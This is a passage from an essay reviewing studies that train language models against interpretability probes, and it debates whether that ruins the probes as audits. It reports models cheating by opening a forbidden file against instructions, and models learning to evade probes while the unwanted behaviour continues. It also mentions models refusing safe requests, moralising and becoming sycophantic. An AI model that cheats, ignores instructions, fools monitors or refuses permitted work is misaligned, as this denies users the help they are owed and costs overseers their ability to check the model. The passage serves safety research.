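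In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested both ways of using a score on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. In the first experiment, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and a probe chose the best and worst reply in each set. They then trained the model to prefer the better replies. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and 15% with ten, compared with 11% when an ordinary text classifier chose the replies. They measured these rates on 100 prompts, so the results for one probe and the classifier differ by only three replies.

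Probes retrained after this experiment worked better when probes, rather than the text classifier, had chosen the replies. Their AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random toxic example above a random non-toxic one, was 0.992 after training with ten probes, 0.926 with one, and 0.770 with the text classifier. If this is right, training on outputs alone can damage probes, so keeping them out of training would not guarantee that they keep working. Wehner and Fritz warn that their results are noisy and come from one run.

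In the second experiment, gradients passed through the probe while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. Toxicity rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the probe, so the probe penalty had little effect. The training probes' AUC fell slightly, from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, and probes retrained afterwards scored 0.957 to 0.973.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also from Goodfire. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle in which the model had to reach a target but was given only a range containing it. A file held the exact target, and the instructions told the model not to open it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it every time within ten updates. When they added a probe's score as a penalty, the model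 almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without it.

The puzzle had another shortcut, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. A model could earn the full reward without opening the file by learning this pattern, which the researchers allowed. When the probe ruled out opening the file, the model learned the pattern instead. The result might have been less favourable if opening the file had been the only way to do well.

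Behavioural evidence also suggests that the models had really changed. Fel and colleagues gave them chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, a task they had not trained on. The original model opened the file in 30% of puzzles, and the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning opened it in 99%. The models trained with internal scores opened it in at most 0.4%.

How the score was used in training greatly affected the original probe. The table includes a separate experiment in which Fel and colleagues trained two other models to give fewer harmful answers. Guessing would score 0.5 in both rows.

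| | Original probe before training | Original probe after training through its gradient | Original probe after reward only | Refitted probe after training through the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

The first row averages three runs per method, and the second comes from one run per setting. In the harmfulness experiment, training on preferences from a judge that read only the text left the original probe at 0.86 to 0.87. This is evidence against generalizing Wehner and Fritz's finding that output-based training damages probes.

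These tests used text from before the training. For the puzzle, Fel and colleagues ran the original model's attempts through the trained models and checked whether a probe could find the forbidden file requests. They used the original attempts because the trained models hardly ever opened the file. If a refitted probe passes this test, the trained model still distinguishes forbidden requests from permitted ones, but the probe might not detect a new way of cheating.

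### When the probe is the only training signal

Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, started with language models that complied with harmful requests, including one whose refusals researchers had removed, and trained them using a probe's gradient as the only safety signal. A further term in the training objective limited how far the models could drift on harmless prompts. Training against a fixed probe did little to reduce harmfulness, but refitting the probe after every update reduced it substantially.

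A probe specifies behaviour only loosely when it is used in training. In one case, a model was trained only to produce activations that the probe would classify as harmless. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Misreading the request met the training objective just as well as refusing it would have, although most developers would prefer a refusal.

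Libon and colleagues conclude that their method preserves monitoring, because a newly trained probe detected harmfulness about as well as one trained on the original model. Fel and colleagues repeated the method and found that the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 on one model and 0.52 on the other. These findings can both be true because they concern different probes.

Fel and colleagues' own method, which computes the reward on a frozen copy, reduced a harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the repeated method. It also made the models refuse 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% for the repeated method. With longer training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals. The frozen copy limits how much training can change the score of a given text, but the model can still learn to write bad text that scores well.

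Other studies have found that models can learn to evade a probe, so that its readings improve while the unwanted behaviour continues. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) find in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a reward penalty alone can cause this, contrary to Taufeeque and colleagues (2026).

### Fixed and renewed inspections

Refitting recovers the signal because a probe's weights are much more specific than the procedure for finding them. Applying a given set of weights and training a new linear probe on a given set of labelled examples are both fixed inspections. Training the model can defeat the first by changing how the model represents a concept, but it can defeat the second only by leaving no linear direction that separates the examples. An auditor whose old probe no longer detects a concept should therefore refit it before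 concluding that the model has improved.

However, refitting needs reliable labels. People can label toxic comments and forbidden file requests by reading them, but it is much harder to tell sincere answers from deceptive ones when a model may be hiding its aims. An auditor might therefore have to rely on staged examples, such as lies the model was instructed to tell. A probe fitted to those examples may miss deception that occurs without instruction.

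A successful refit shows that the model represents a concept. That is not in itself a bad result, because a safe model has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them. The auditor still needs evidence about how the model uses the concept.

Refitting a probe gives less protection if the refitted probe is used in training, because the model is then trained against the whole procedure, including the refitting. Fel and colleagues tested this in a toy model by repeatedly removing whatever a linear fit could read. When they updated the fit at intervals of 20 steps or more, a linear probe could recover most of the unwanted feature between updates. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, the linear probe recovered almost nothing, but the model still used the feature and a more flexible probe could read it almost perfectly. This was one run of a very small network, and Libon and colleagues saw no such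 loss in language models even though they refitted after every update. Still, the result suggests that auditors should have more than one type of probe, including some that the developers never used in training.

### The dispute over Goodfire's plans

These experiments are part of an argument about whether anyone should train on interpretability tools. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this "the most forbidden technique". Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argued for it in February 2026. Developers currently train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and try again, without seeing what the model learns from each example. If a dataset contains mathematics written in pirate-speak, the model learns both. Goodfire wants to identify what is being learned inside the model during training and choose what the model keeps.

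The essay accepts that naive versions fail. If developers block only the part of an update that corresponds to pirate-speak, the model eventually finds another way to learn it, because the data still reward it. Goodfire's principle is to avoid "fighting backprop", which means not opposing what the data are teaching. It cites the hallucination experiment as a success, since the reward came from a frozen copy of the model and the probe still worked afterwards. The method is also cheaper. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for 300 training steps, and estimated that using a language model with web search would have cost about $344,000.

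Critics mainly object that interpretability should be a held-out test. A tool used in training may lose its value as a check, much as an exam does when students have already seen the questions. In the earlier calculation, training on a tool with *q* at one half left 5.5% of models bad. If a separate tool that nobody had trained on caught 90% of these, about 0.6% of the models that passed it would be bad. Developers lose this protection if they train on every tool they have. Some critics worry that Goodfire will sell methods for training on interpretability tools to leading AI companies, which would weaken the tools that outsiders need for audits.

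Goodfire calls the tension real and suggests using different tools for training and for testing before deployment. Training tools run constantly, so they need to take little compute, while tests before deployment can use slower and more thorough tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals. But the calculation above assumes that the second tool still catches 90% of the models that escaped the first. Goodfire acknowledges that its most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent information. If training produces models that violate that assumption, the tools could all fail together.

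Nanda has defended the research, though not its immediate use in frontier models. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and that nobody has shown that proxies based on internals are worse than those based on behaviour. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the held-out test, since he doesn't trust current lie detectors. He expects these methods to work best when the model has an easy alternative to the unwanted behaviour, as it did in the number puzzle. He worries more about developers repeatedly refitting probes during training, because this might make the model's internals hard to probe at all.

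The weakest part of Nanda's defence is his argument that AI companies were unlikely to adopt the methods soon because they would have to change complicated training systems. Critics replied that a company could easily run a probe on a model's activations and add the probe's score to the reward, and he conceded that this version would be easier than he had suggested.

The evidence supports Nanda on the value of the research, because whether a probe still works when it is used in training depends on details, such as how its score enters training, that nobody could have settled by argument. The evidence doesn't yet support using these methods to train frontier models. The largest model that Fel and colleagues trained had 32 billion parameters, and people or text classifiers can recognise most of the behaviours in these studies from the output. Fel and colleagues say it remains open whether the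 favourable monitoring results will hold at frontier scale. The case for keeping some tools out of training is strongest for deception, where there may be no visible output to check a probe against.

### Training on a circuit or a patching test

The main results so far all concern probes. Unlike patching, probes don't test whether the model uses the information they read. Researchers have also trained on patching tests, but mostly to build networks that are easy to interpret. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* penalises a network when it doesn't match an algorithm after both are patched, so that the chosen activations learn to play the same role in the network as a variable plays in the algorithm.

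*InterpBench* (2024) used a stricter version of this training to produce 86 small transformers with known circuits, as a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. The stricter version also patches components outside the intended circuit and trains the network so that patching them does not change the output. This addresses the problem of leaving the rest of the network unexamined. All 86 transformers reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on validation data.

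Training does not always achieve that score. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training procedure to 30 more programs, and for 21 of them the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. A patch with identical source and base inputs is equivalent to an ordinary run, so these networks would also fail patching tests on those inputs. They may simply have trained badly, and nothing suggests that they learned to pass the test while computing something else.

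One of Fel and colleagues' methods is closer to the case that matters for safety. It patches each state's component along a concept's direction with the one from another example, and penalises the model if its output changes. They tried it on an image classifier whose training photographs always showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Applying the penalty at an intermediate layer raised this to 93.8%, and the original probe could still detect the background. The photographs with mismatched backgrounds are evidence of success that doesn't depend on the patching test. The same penalty did not stop a language model from becoming more sycophantic.

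No published experiment appears to have trained a capable model against a circuit analysis or a patching test and then checked whether the model kept the unwanted mechanism. The work on manipulated visual circuits comes nearest, but its researchers changed the circuits deliberately. A direct test could use the number puzzle. Training would penalise the model whenever patching certain sites showed that the forbidden file affected its answer, and experimenters would then patch other sites not used in training. To avoid the penalty, the model would have to stop using the file's contents at the chosen sites, which is more than a probe requires, but it could still use them elsewhere.
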